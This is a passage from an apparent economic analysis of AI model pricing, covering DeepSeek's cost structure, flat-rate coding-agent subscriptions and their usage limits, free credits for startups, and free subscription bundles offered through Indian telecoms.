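Three features of DeepSeek's system account for most of its low costs. The first is a compressed form of attention, introduced with V2. According to ChinaTalk, it reduces the memory needed for a conversation's stored results to between 5 and 13% of the usual amount, so a server can hold many more conversations at once.

DeepSeek also uses a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the model into specialised blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation that a conventional model of the same size would.

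This design is economical only with a lot of traffic. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different requests activate different experts, so a server handling a moderate batch may have to fetch nearly the whole model from memory. The model therefore needs far more simultaneous users than a conventional one to achieve the same economies of scale. DeepSeek solved this by spreading the experts over 144 chips, each holding only a few, and combining requests from all its users into very large batches.

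Users of the free app therefore also helped to fill the batches, which lowered the average cost of serving paying customers, at least while DeepSeek had spare chips. To keep its batches large, DeepSeek also accepted slow service, generating only 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user.

The argument that DeepSeek's prices were subsidised rests on the costs that its estimate omits. High-Flyer funded the company, which in 2024 had no plans to raise outside money. Liang said in the interview that selling cloud services was not its main goal. A company with such a backer can set prices that cover the cost of the chips serving its customers but never recover the cost of research.

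A rough calculation suggests the size of that gap. ChinaTalk quotes a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. At $2 an hour each, renting 50,000 would cost $2.4 million a day. The service used an average of 1,814 chips, less than 4% of that number, and even its theoretical revenue would have covered less than a quarter of the rental cost. Patel's estimate may be too high, and High-Flyer presumably used some of the chips for trading, but renting even half as many would cost more than twice the service's theoretical revenue.

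DeepSeek's paid prices were thus above marginal cost, while its free app ran at a loss that revenue from paying developers may or may not have covered. Its research needed outside support throughout, mainly from High-Flyer until May 2026, when DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first external funding round, with founder Liang Wenfeng contributing 40%. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which Liang has not confirmed, quotes him as calling sales to businesses "just a cost line now" but also saying that the company might already be close to net profit.

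DeepSeek's behaviour in 2025 doesn't look much like penetration pricing either. The company let V3's introductory discount expire at the height of its fame and used night discounts to shift demand away from the daytime. A company buying market share would more likely have kept its daytime price low and rented extra chips.

### What open weights did to the price

DeepSeek published R1's weights, which let other companies sell the same model without paying to train it. Developers can switch between hosts by changing a few lines of code, so in theory competition should push the price towards the marginal cost of the most efficient host.

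Hosts continued to charge very different prices for R1. A January 2026 listing by LLM Stats shows two American hosts, Together and Fireworks, charging $7 and $8 per million tokens for both input and output. The Chinese host SiliconFlow charged $0.50 for input and $2.18 for output, according to modelcompare.dev, almost the same as DeepSeek's original price. Some of the spread may come from listings that were outdated after newer models replaced R1. Hosts with fewer users also have higher costs with this type of model, and some customers will pay extra for speed or to keep their data out of China.

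SiliconFlow's price was still about four times the 52 cents per million output tokens that DeepSeek's bill implies, and SiliconFlow also charged for input. The price of an open-weight model is therefore better evidence of the maximum cost of serving it than of the actual cost. Competition had removed OpenAI's 27-fold premium for developers who were content with R1, but hosts could still earn a healthy margin.

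Open weights also make recoupment difficult. If DeepSeek had sold R1 at a loss to drive out competitors and then raised the price, customers could have moved to another host running the same model. DeepSeek can still raise prices when its newest models are good enough or chips are scarce, but it cannot count on keeping customers who have no other reason to stay. In August 2026, for example, peak rates for its V4 models rose more than fourfold, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported new Flash prices in September.

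Low prices brought DeepSeek less business than the publicity suggested. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that companies including Tencent and Perplexity had started using its models. Companies that ran the models on their own or rented servers added to DeepSeek's reputation but paid it nothing.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users their first access to a reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. It also tripled the daily limit for Plus and Team subscribers from 50 messages to 150. In its announcement, OpenAI presented both changes as product improvements and did not give DeepSeek as the reason.

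The press linked the launch to DeepSeek anyway, as in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz*. But OpenAI had previewed o3-mini in December, and Altman had said two weeks before the launch that it would arrive in "a couple of weeks", according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI unveils o3-mini reasoning model with free ChatGPT access*. Altman's statement came three days before R1 was released, so DeepSeek cannot have prompted the model itself, though it may have influenced the decision to make it free. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Latest Reasoning Model to ChatGPT Free* points to another possible influence, Microsoft's earlier addition of o1 to its own assistant.

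On 10 June OpenAI cut the price of o3, its successor to o1, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. It credited more efficient serving of the same model and did not mention DeepSeek. The cut came nearly five months after R1's release, and the new price was still more than three times R1's.

Baidu came closest to naming DeepSeek as a reason. On 13 February it announced that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would become free on 1 April, citing better technology and falling costs. It then brought the date forward to 16 March and launched a reasoning model, Ernie X1, which it advertised as matching DeepSeek's R1 at half the price. Only the timing links DeepSeek to the decision to make Ernie Bot free.

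The evidence for Alibaba and Google is weaker. Alibaba cut the price of a model that interprets images by up to 85% on 31 December 2024, after V3's launch but three weeks before R1, without naming DeepSeek. It did name DeepSeek in January, when it said its new Qwen2.5-Max performed better than V3.

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash to developers in February 2025 at $0.10 per million input tokens. GuruFocus' *DeepSeek Slashes AI Pricing by 75%, Pressuring OpenAI and Google to Compete* (2025) treats Google's wider access to Gemini as part of an industry price war, but Google did not. DeepSeek no longer had the lowest price among small, general-purpose models. Its V3 cost $0.27, more than Gemini 2.0 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ($0.15).

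### Whether 2025 broke the long-term trend

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure token prices over time. Du compiled by hand 62 list prices dating from 2020 to early 2026, sorted them into three tiers by input price, and fitted an exponential decline to each tier. The yearly falls in the table follow from Du's half-lives, the time a price takes to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Prices used | Half-life | Fall per year | Variation explained |
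|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Prices at the bottom of the market fell quickly, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. Du's headline figure, a 600-fold decline, compares GPT-3 at $60 in 2020 with Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 in 2025. It is accurate for those two models but is a poor measure of what a typical customer saved.

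The trend lines are less reliable than their reported precision implies. Du sorts models into tiers by price and then measures how price changes within each tier, which is partly circular because a model that gets cheap enough moves into another tier. Du also applies the tier boundaries inconsistently, since the example for the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30, which the paper elsewhere lists as a flagship. The sample also gives a model that hardly anyone used the same weight as one with millions of customers.

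Du finds the strongest break in the trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2 and OpenAI released GPT-4o, rather than in 2025. Du tested every possible break date, kept the one with the highest score (5.74), and reports it as significant at the 1% level. But that level is correct only for a date chosen in advance. After the standard correction for searching across dates, the score falls just short of the 5% threshold, so the evidence for any break is suggestive at best.

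A separate measure in the paper, the quality a dollar buys, rose about fourfold between the first and last quarters of 2024, then by only 3.5% over the following year. The quality scores are rough, but the slowdown is large, and DeepSeek's own prices are consistent with it. Its standard chat model cost $0.14 per million input tokens in September 2024 and about twice that a year later, although the newer model was much better.

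Reasoning models were the exception. Du calculates that they cost 19 times as much as other models in the last quarter of 2024, but only about half as much as other models in the first quarter of 2025, when R1 arrived. The ratio rose to 23 in the second quarter because OpenAI had launched o3 at $10. The ratio depends on one or two models each quarter, and o1 was still on sale at $15 when it was below one. With o3 at its June price of $2, the second-quarter ratio would have been less than 5.

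Du argues that R1's price proves o1's premium came from market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. According to DeepSeek's accounts, R1's price was several times its serving cost, which supports the claim that reasoning can be sold profitably at that price. But the accounts do not show what o1 cost OpenAI to run. If o1 was a much larger model, part of its premium covered the extra computing.

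Price data also cannot separate efficiency from subsidy. Du attributes about 104% of the fall in costs to software and model design and slightly less than zero to hardware, but the 104% is a residual, whatever remains after subtracting the factors Du could measure. Because the calculation starts from prices, a company's decision to accept a lower margin or sell at a loss looks like a gain in efficiency.

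## Flat-price coding agents and free credits for startups

DeepSeek discounted its price per million tokens, but American developers mostly get coding agents through monthly plans at $20, $100 or $200, where the discount depends on how much work the plan allows. Anthropic includes Claude Code in its general Claude subscription, and OpenAI includes Codex in its general ChatGPT subscription.

### How a flat plan becomes a subsidy

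Unlike a chatbot, an agent keeps working while its user sleeps, and one user can run several at once. Anthropic tightened its limits in July 2025. In *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a Hacker News discussion started by thebestmoshe, one developer described running Claude Code almost entirely overnight and checking the results in the morning. Another used it about 20 hours a week, never ran two copies at once, and had still consumed roughly $1,800 of tokens at list prices so far that month on a $200 plan.

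Charging by the request can also lose money on long tasks. Until June 2025 the code editor Cursor gave subscribers 500 requests a month for $20, and a request to Anthropic's Sonnet model counted as two, so each Sonnet request brought in 8 cents. A developer could use a single request to start a 50-step agent task, which costs about 67 cents even at the low prices of Meta's Muse Spark.

Investors cover much of the difference between what heavy users pay and what their computing costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took 74% of all venture capital invested in February 2026, according to Axios. Axios also says Microsoft reportedly supplies OpenAI with computing below market rates. A heavy Codex user may therefore be subsidised by both investors and Microsoft.

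### What the plans are worth

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and priced the tokens at list rates. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* reports that $200 bought up to $14,000 of use a month from OpenAI and up to $8,000 from Anthropic, compared with the usual guess of about $2,000.

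SemiAnalysis also estimated how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the supplier loses money. For the $200 plans, those break-even shares match the token values if serving a token costs a quarter of its list price. The table's values for the cheaper plans are based on the same assumption.

| Plan | Full allowance at list prices, per month | Implied cost of serving it | Break-even share of the allowance |
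|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, $20 | $700 | $175 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT, $100 | $3,500 | $875 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT, $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| Claude, $20 | $400 | $100 | 20% |
| Claude, $100 | $2,000 | $500 | 20% |
| Claude, $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |

On these figures, a subscriber who exhausts the $200 ChatGPT plan costs OpenAI $3,300 more than they pay. Comparing the plan with list prices would put the loss at $13,800. The $3,300 may be too high if the subscriber uses the plan at night, on chips that would otherwise be idle. Very few people who pay $200 would have bought $14,000 of tokens, so the $13,800 isn't lost revenue.

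Most subscribers also use far less than their limit. *Manage costs effectively*, Anthropic's guide for Claude Code customers, reports that companies spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 on the days they use it. Serving $200 of tokens would cost Anthropic about $50 at SemiAnalysis' implied rate, so an average developer on a $200 plan would be very profitable. But companies that pay by the token have a reason to economise, and people who choose a $200 plan probably expect to use it heavily.

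A few such people can determine whether the plan makes money. Suppose 20 subscribers pay Anthropic $200 each, $4,000 in all. If 19 of them use 5% of the allowance and one uses all of it, serving all 20 costs $3,900. If one of the 19 also uses the full allowance, the cost rises to $5,800.

When chips are scarce, the provider's loss is closer to the list price of the usage. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so its heaviest subscribers probably cost it well over a quarter of list price, at least at busy times.

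In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, written for SemiAnalysis, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing it uses to answer requests. At those shares, Anthropic would earn six times as much per unit of that computing from its other customers as from subscribers. If subscriptions instead bring in 21% of revenue, the share given in Anthropic's prospectus, the ratio would be about 2.5.

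The value of a plan also changes quickly. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) measured it from ordinary use by dividing the list price of a set of requests by the share of the weekly allowance they consumed. For example, if $10 of requests uses 15% of the allowance, the whole week is worth about $67. The median for the $20 plan from August was also about $67 a week, or $290 a month. OpenAI advertised the $200 plan as 20 times larger, which would make it worth about $5,800 a month, well under half of what SemiAnalysis had found in June.

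By early October OpenAI had halved the usage allowance on its $200 plan, according to Megalaa and colleagues. Halving the FinOps LLM figure gives an allowance of about $2,900 a month at list price. If serving that usage costs OpenAI a quarter of list price, it would break even on a customer who used 28% of the allowance, compared with 5.7% in June. ChatGPT's top plan was worth nearly twice Claude's in June, but by October Anthropic's subscriptions were worth more than five times OpenAI's.

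Megalaa and colleagues warn against giving any plan a single value, because the meters weight models and types of token differently from the price list. They tested this by sending requests dominated by one type of token, such as cached input, and checking how far the meter moved. A supplier can adjust those weights to reduce an allowance without changing the advertised price or telling anyone. OpenAI has removed the comparisons between plans from its pricing page.

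### From all-you-can-eat to metered use

Cursor was among the first to move away from flat pricing. On 16 June 2025 it replaced the 500 requests in its $20 plan with $20 of model use at list prices, and introduced a $200 plan with 20 times as much use. It explained that the hardest requests cost ten times as much as simple ones (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Cursor*). Many customers expected the service to stop at the limit, as it had before, and instead ran up extra charges. TechBriefly's *Cursor AI coding tool apologizes for pricing changes* (2025) quotes one who complained of paying $71 for a single day. Cursor (2025) apologised and refunded unexpected charges incurred up to 4 July.

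Anthropic kept its flat price but added weekly limits. Claude Code already had an allowance that reset every five hours, but this did little to restrain someone who used up every allowance. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that the weekly limits would start on 28 August and said they would affect less than 5% of subscribers. It blamed account sharing, resale and people running the agent around the clock. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan.

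Under the new weekly limits, Anthropic expected most customers on its $100 plan to get 140 to 280 hours of Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* gives 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet and 24 to 40 of Opus for the $200 plan. Anthropic called these plans "5x" and "20x", but the second offered less than twice as many weekly hours as the first. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet limit on the $200 plan allowed one agent to run continuously. The plan's limits mainly restricted people who ran several agents or used Opus.

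Tools made by other companies caused the next dispute. Users of OpenClaw, an agent that runs day and night on their behalf, could power it with a Claude subscription instead of paying by the token. Anthropic stopped this in early April 2026. Subscribers could still use Claude through OpenClaw, but only at metered rates, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic softened the change with a one-off credit equal to a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid use, according to longform.social.

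The Next Web (2026) estimated that a single OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of tokens a day at list prices. Claude's weekly limits, which were already in force, would have stopped a subscriber from using that much for long. If the $200 plan was worth $8,000 a month, as SemiAnalysis found in June, such an agent would have used up the week's allowance in between nine hours and two days. OpenClaw was a problem for Anthropic because it took people to the limit who would otherwise have stayed well below it.

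In May Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan. Once it ran out, they would pay list prices. Zed, the maker of an independent code editor, told its users that the change was a major cost increase for anyone who relied heavily on agents. The $200 credit is a fortieth of the value of the usage the same plan could provide through Claude Code. It would run an OpenClaw agent for less than five hours at The Next Web's lower cost estimate.

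GitHub, which Microsoft owns, abandoned flat pricing for most of Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub (2026) announced that from 1 June every plan would include credits that users spend at each model's list price. The $10 plan includes $10 of credits, and the $39 plan includes $39. Simple code completion remains unlimited, but customers who run out of credits can no longer continue on a cheaper model. GitHub said that a quick question and an agent session lasting hours could cost a user the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the rising cost.

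From June to August, GitHub eased the start for business customers by giving them $30 of credits on a $19 seat and $70 on a $39 seat. People on individual plans got no such help. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) reported that some of them used up their monthly credits in less than a day. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that ordinary use could do this. The average Claude Code developer spends $13 per active day, more than the cheapest Copilot plan now includes for a month.

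Anthropic has made a similar change for large companies. It used to charge them $200 or $40 per user per month with usage included. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* says the company now charges $20 for technical staff and $10 for others, and bills for tokens separately.

OpenAI moved Codex from per-message to per-token charging in April 2026 but kept its flat-price plans. In November it emailed customers to say it had been undercounting usage from some requests to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. With the correction, customers would reach their limits sooner at the same price. According to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, the email gave no figures, so subscribers could not tell how much usage they had lost.

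### Resets, doubled limits and price cuts

OpenAI courted Anthropic's customers while Anthropic was tightening its limits. It doubled Codex limits for several months and ended the offer at the start of April 2026, according to Fast Company's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. Anthropic blocked OpenClaw within days, so the two companies, both short of computing power, cut back at almost the same time. But when Anthropic began metering outside tools separately in May, OpenAI took the opportunity to attract heavy users to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

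OpenAI also began to reset allowances. Around 1 June it restored every paying subscriber's Codex allowance to 100% to celebrate reaching 5 million users. Huxiu's *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported a mixed response. Subscribers who had run out could resume work, but many others gained nothing because their weekly allowance had only just renewed.

For the supplier, a reset has advantages over a price cut. It gives away at most one allowance per subscriber, and most of the benefit goes to those who are close to their limits and most tempted to leave. OpenAI also does not have to raise a price afterwards. Megalaa and colleagues credit later resets with part of a surge in Codex use, and say that the resulting goodwill several times forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts to its own subscriptions. If so, the resets also benefited Claude Code users.

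The two labs then began competing openly on price. In June, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering lower token prices because it expected Anthropic to cut its own. By mid-August, OpenAI had announced an 80% cut on its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its flagship, Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cuts to customers with rising bills who were moving to cheaper Chinese models. The cuts are therefore a weaker example than the resets of two labs poaching each other's users. New models launched at lower prices may also be cheaper to run.

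It is unclear how many customers such offers can keep. Willison predicted in 2025 that the $200 plans would lock developers in, since few could justify paying for two. Data from CostHawk, which tracks token use, gives his prediction limited support. According to Huxiu, 96 of the 100 intensive coding-agent users in the data used Claude Code, but only 56% used it alone. Huxiu says Claude's limits were the main reason people turned to Codex. Claude Code accounted for 89% of the group's tokens, but it used about three times as many as Codex for the same task. If all the other tokens had gone through Codex, Claude Code's share of the work would have been about 73%.

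### The squeeze on independent tools

Independent coding tools buy tokens from the companies they compete with. Cursor's $20 plan has included $20 of frontier-model use at list prices since June 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' figures for June 2026, the same $20 paid directly to Anthropic bought up to $400 of use. FinOps LLM later measured about $290 of use on OpenAI's $20 plan. Cursor adds an editor and a choice of models, but the difference in allowance is hard to ignore for developers who use agents heavily.

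The labs could undercut independent tools without losing money. If a developer uses $200 of tokens a month at list prices, and serving a token costs a quarter of its list price, the lab spends $50 while an independent tool that pays list price spends $200. The lab could charge $100 and make $50, but the tool would lose $100 by matching that price. A bulk discount of 15% would reduce the tool's loss to $70. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The labs also subsidise their heaviest users.

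TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collected complaints from online forums and found that users talked most about leaving when their plan gave them a pool of dollars to spend on expensive models at list prices. A subscriber to Cursor's $200 plan reported that one small task with Claude Opus 5.5 had used about 21% of the month's allowance. Forum complaints are a poor sample of customers, but these came from several unrelated products that bill the same way.

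Cursor found two ways to reduce its dependence. It trained its own coding model, Composer 2, which GenAI Works lists at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the price of Claude Fable 5. It also gained a wealthy owner when SpaceX bought it, and by the summer of 2026 it was offering its own discounts. Its annual recurring revenue had already passed $500 million by July 2025, before the acquisition.

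Smaller companies have fewer choices. An editor such as Zed could avoid buying tokens by letting customers use their own Claude subscriptions, until Anthropic decided to meter that use separately. Anthropic said it restricted outside tools because it was short of capacity, and there is good evidence that it was. But the restriction also made Anthropic's own agent the cheapest way to use a Claude subscription. A company that wanted only to save computing could have applied the same limit to all heavy use, whichever program it came through.

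GitHub's move away from flat pricing suggests that even a rich parent company may not want to cover the gap between subscription fees and compute costs. Microsoft could have kept paying for Copilot's heaviest users, but it passed the cost on.

Falling costs may make flat-price plans easier to sustain. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects a $20 plan offering models as good as Claude Opus 4.8 could soon be profitable, though the newest models might then be available only by the token. That would suit independent tools fairly well, because they would pay the same for the best models as the labs' own customers and could use open-weight models for everything else.

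### Credits for startups

AI companies aim free credits at businesses that build products on a model and may later buy it in bulk. In May 2026 Sam Altman offered $2 million of OpenAI tokens to every startup in the current class at Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. Best AI Tools' *Sam Altman offers $2 million in OpenAI tokens* (2026) counts 169 startups, which makes the offer worth $338 million at list prices.

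OpenAI wanted shares in return for the tokens, through an uncapped SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). A SAFE turns into shares when a startup next raises money at an agreed valuation, and an uncapped one sets no upper limit on the valuation used to calculate OpenAI's stake. If a startup's next round valued it at $40 million, $2 million of tokens would become roughly 5% of the company. If serving the tokens cost OpenAI a quarter of their list price, it would have paid $500,000 for that stake, or less if the startup didn't use them all.

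Anthropic responded to OpenAI's offer of $2 million in credits for equity by offering startups $500,000 in credits without asking for shares, up from its standard $30,000. OpenAI then made $500,000 of its own package unconditional and kept the other $1.5 million for startups willing to give up equity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. This was one of the clearest cases of a company changing a giveaway in response to a rival.

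The Decoder calculates that the two companies could give away $800 million a year in unconditional credits if Y Combinator admits about 800 startups. That is small compared with the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. If serving the credits costs a quarter of their list price, the full $800 million would cost the two companies about $200 million combined.

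A supplier can recover the cost of these credits even if few of the startups succeed. A $500,000 credit would cost it $125,000 to honour. If one startup in ten became a paying customer, that customer would have to generate $1.25 million of margin to cover all ten credits. At the same ratio of cost to price, it would have to buy about $1.7 million of tokens over the years, which is plausible for a software company whose product runs on a model. This calculation leaves out startups that would have bought the tokens anyway, and there may be many of them at a programme as selective as Y Combinator.

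Credits build technical dependence as well as habit. While the tokens are free, a startup writes its prompts, tests and tools around one model's behaviour. Switching models means checking all of them again, which takes more work as the product grows. Cloud companies have similar aims. Google offers startups up to $500,000 in credits, early access to its Gemini models and occasionally help from Google DeepMind engineers. Microsoft and Amazon have comparable programmes.

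Competition between suppliers weakens that dependence. OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power*, which reproduces the opening of the *Journal*'s report, says that some founders have offers worth more than $3 million in total, about the size of a median first funding round in the United States. Some have used one supplier's offer to bargain with another, and others expect to raise money later than they had planned. A founder with free credits from several companies can afford to build a product that works with all their models. Cursor also offered a 75% discount until 5 July.

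Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much startups spend after their credits run out, so it is too early to call the programmes a success. The companies were also giving away these tokens while trying to improve their margins before going public, though a credit at least has a known maximum cost.

### Researchers and security teams

OpenAI has made two other large offers to particular professions. The first is a programme for 100,000 academic researchers that runs through 2027. They receive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and each may invite up to four collaborators, according to Constantin. If every researcher invited four people and there was no overlap, half a million people would have access. OpenAI does not train its models on their data by default, so it isn't providing the compute in exchange for research material.

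OpenAI is more likely to benefit from the habits researchers form. Researchers who use one model for well over a year will write their analysis code around it and teach their students to use it, and their universities may be buying licences when the offer ends. OpenAI also gains goodwill from supporting science. The offer lasts long enough for habits to form, although its fixed end date makes it look like a promotion.

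The second offer is for people who protect computer systems. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI announced $1 billion in credits for them in September 2026, including those who could not otherwise afford Daybreak, its security offering. If OpenAI counts the credits at list prices, serving them would cost perhaps a quarter of that, and less if organisations leave some unspent. Even so, the offer is larger than a year of unconditional startup credits from OpenAI and Anthropic together.

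OpenAI probably gets less direct business from it. Organisations that need help paying for security tools are unlikely to become its biggest customers, though a security team that connects Daybreak to its systems would have trouble replacing it. The main return is goodwill from governments and the public, who have reason to worry that attackers will use the same models.

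## Free subscriptions through Indian telecoms and South Korea's public service

In India, AI companies have offered hundreds of millions of people free subscriptions to paid plans for a fixed period, after which users must pay or lose access. South Korea's government is about to open a free service for all its citizens and plans to support it until the end of 2030.

### Three free subscriptions in India

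The first of the Indian offers came from the mobile operator Airtel (2025), which announced on 17 July 2025 that all its customers would get a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine. On 28 October, OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Go, which it had launched in India that August as its cheapest paid plan, at ₹399 a month (about $4.50). On 30 October, Google and the conglomerate Reliance offered Google AI Pro, which includes the best version of Gemini, to customers of Reliance's mobile network, Jio.

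The table draws on Airtel's announcement, Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), Sharma's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today* (2025) and Xiaomi's *Jio Benefits*. The value shown for ChatGPT Go is 12 times its monthly price.

| | Perplexity Pro | ChatGPT Go | Google AI Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered through | Airtel | OpenAI itself | Jio |
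| Start | 17 July 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Free period | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| List value | ₹17,000 | ₹4,788 | ₹35,100 |
| Who could claim it | All 360 million Airtel customers | New users, free users and some existing Go subscribers | Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans from ₹349 |
| First free periods end | July 2026 | November 2026 | Around the end of April 2027 |

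Google's offer was at first only for people aged 18 to 25. Jio opened it to all its unlimited 5G customers on 19 November, according to NewKerala's *Jio unveils key enhancements to Jio Gemini AI*.

These offers cost far less than their list value. If every Airtel customer had claimed Perplexity Pro, the subscriptions would have been worth ₹6.1 trillion, or about $70 billion, twice OpenAI's total spending in 2025. Jio gave Google AI Pro, which lists at about ₹1,950 a month, to customers whose phone plans start at ₹349. Few of them would have bought it, so Google gave up little revenue. Its main expense is the computing and the 2 terabytes of storage included in the plan.

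OpenAI bears the cost of free ChatGPT Go alone because it offers the plan directly to users, without an operator. In a bundle, for example, the operator might pay a wholesale fee for each customer who activates the subscription, or the AI company might supply it free in return for access to the operator's customers. The retail values that Airtel and Reliance advertised don't show what terms they agreed with their partners.

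Jio had a stronger reason than Airtel to contribute. According to Motilal Oswal's *Reliance offers Gemini Pro plan for free to select Jio users* (2025), customers keep Google's plan only while they stay on an eligible phone plan, so the offer discourages them from leaving Jio or moving to a cheaper tariff. Airtel's offer included prepaid, broadband and satellite television customers, according to Asianet Newsable. It might attract new customers, but it gave existing ones no reason to spend more.

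The timing makes it hard to call any of these offers a response to another. OpenAI and Google announced theirs within two days of each other, too close for one to have prompted the other. Perplexity's deal came more than three months earlier and may have influenced both. OpenAI also had its own reasons to spend money in India, which it called ChatGPT's second-largest market and one of its fastest-growing, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI's big bet on India* (2025).

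### When the free year ends

Airtel customers have to buy Perplexity Pro to keep it after the free year. OpenAI required ChatGPT Go users to register a bank card or an account with UPI, India's instant payment system, before their free year began. The plan then renews at ₹399 a month unless they cancel, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

The two companies' renewal rates will therefore measure different things. Someone who buys Perplexity Pro has decided it is worth the money, while someone who pays for a thirteenth month of ChatGPT Go may have forgotten about the subscription and may cancel when the charge appears. ChatGPT Go also required users to register a payment method, which put off some casual users at the start, so those who reached the end of its free year were probably more willing to pay than the average Airtel customer.

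ChatGPT Go renewals had barely begun by early December 2026. The first free years ended on 4 November, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), so only people who had signed up in the promotion's first month had reached the end of theirs.

*ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered some subscribers three months at ₹99 a month when they started to cancel. The offer could appear after they said that price was the problem and that they were choosing Gemini instead. Giving a 75% discount to people who name a particular rival is a more direct response to competition than anything in the original announcements.

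Google has an advantage here because its offer runs longest. Until at least the end of April 2027, a Jio customer whose free year of ChatGPT Go has ended can use Google's more expensive plan for free instead of paying ₹399. Many people presumably claimed both. Google's plan may also be harder to give up because its storage covers Google Photos, Gmail and Drive. A user who has stored several hundred gigabytes of photos will have to pay, delete them or move them when the free period ends, whereas a user who leaves ChatGPT loses little more than old conversations.

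The payback condition roughly indicates how many free users OpenAI has to convert to paid subscriptions. Suppose a user asks 40 questions a week. At SemiAnalysis' early estimate of 0.36 cents a question, serving that user costs about ₹55 a month, or ₹660 for the free year. If the user then pays ₹399 a month for a year, OpenAI earns ₹4,128 after serving costs.

| What a converted user does | Margin from that user | Share of free users who must convert |
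|---|---|---|
| Pays ₹399 for 12 months | ₹4,128 | 16% |
| Pays ₹99 for 3 months, then ₹399 for 9 | ₹3,228 | 20% |
| Pays ₹399 for 3 months and leaves | ₹1,032 | 64% |
| Pays ₹99 for 3 months and leaves | ₹132 | Cannot break even |

OpenAI probably needs fewer conversions than this. Most people who claimed ChatGPT Go would otherwise have used ChatGPT's free tier, which also costs money to serve, so the giveaway adds only the cost of their extra use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show ads in India to adults on the free tier and Go, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, so a user who cancels may still bring in some revenue. However, the ₹55 estimate leaves out Go's additional image generation, which would raise the cost.

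The share of people still paying the full ₹399 six months after their free year ended would settle the matter. OpenAI would have to count those on the ₹99 offer separately and exclude people who paid for Go before the promotion. The first users will reach the six-month point in May 2027, shortly after Jio's first free subscriptions to Google AI Pro run out. If renewals hold up until then despite a free rival, the giveaway will have created a habit that people pay for.

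Even a high renewal rate would be little evidence that subscriptions can cover the cost of agents. The 50-step task costs 67 cents at the list prices of Meta's Muse Spark, so running it once a week would cost about ₹255 a month, nearly two-thirds of the ₹399 price of ChatGPT Go. Running it twice a week would cost more than the subscription. A ₹399 plan can cover chat, but at those model prices an agent would need a strict usage limit, a much cheaper model or someone else to pay.

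### South Korea's "AI for All"

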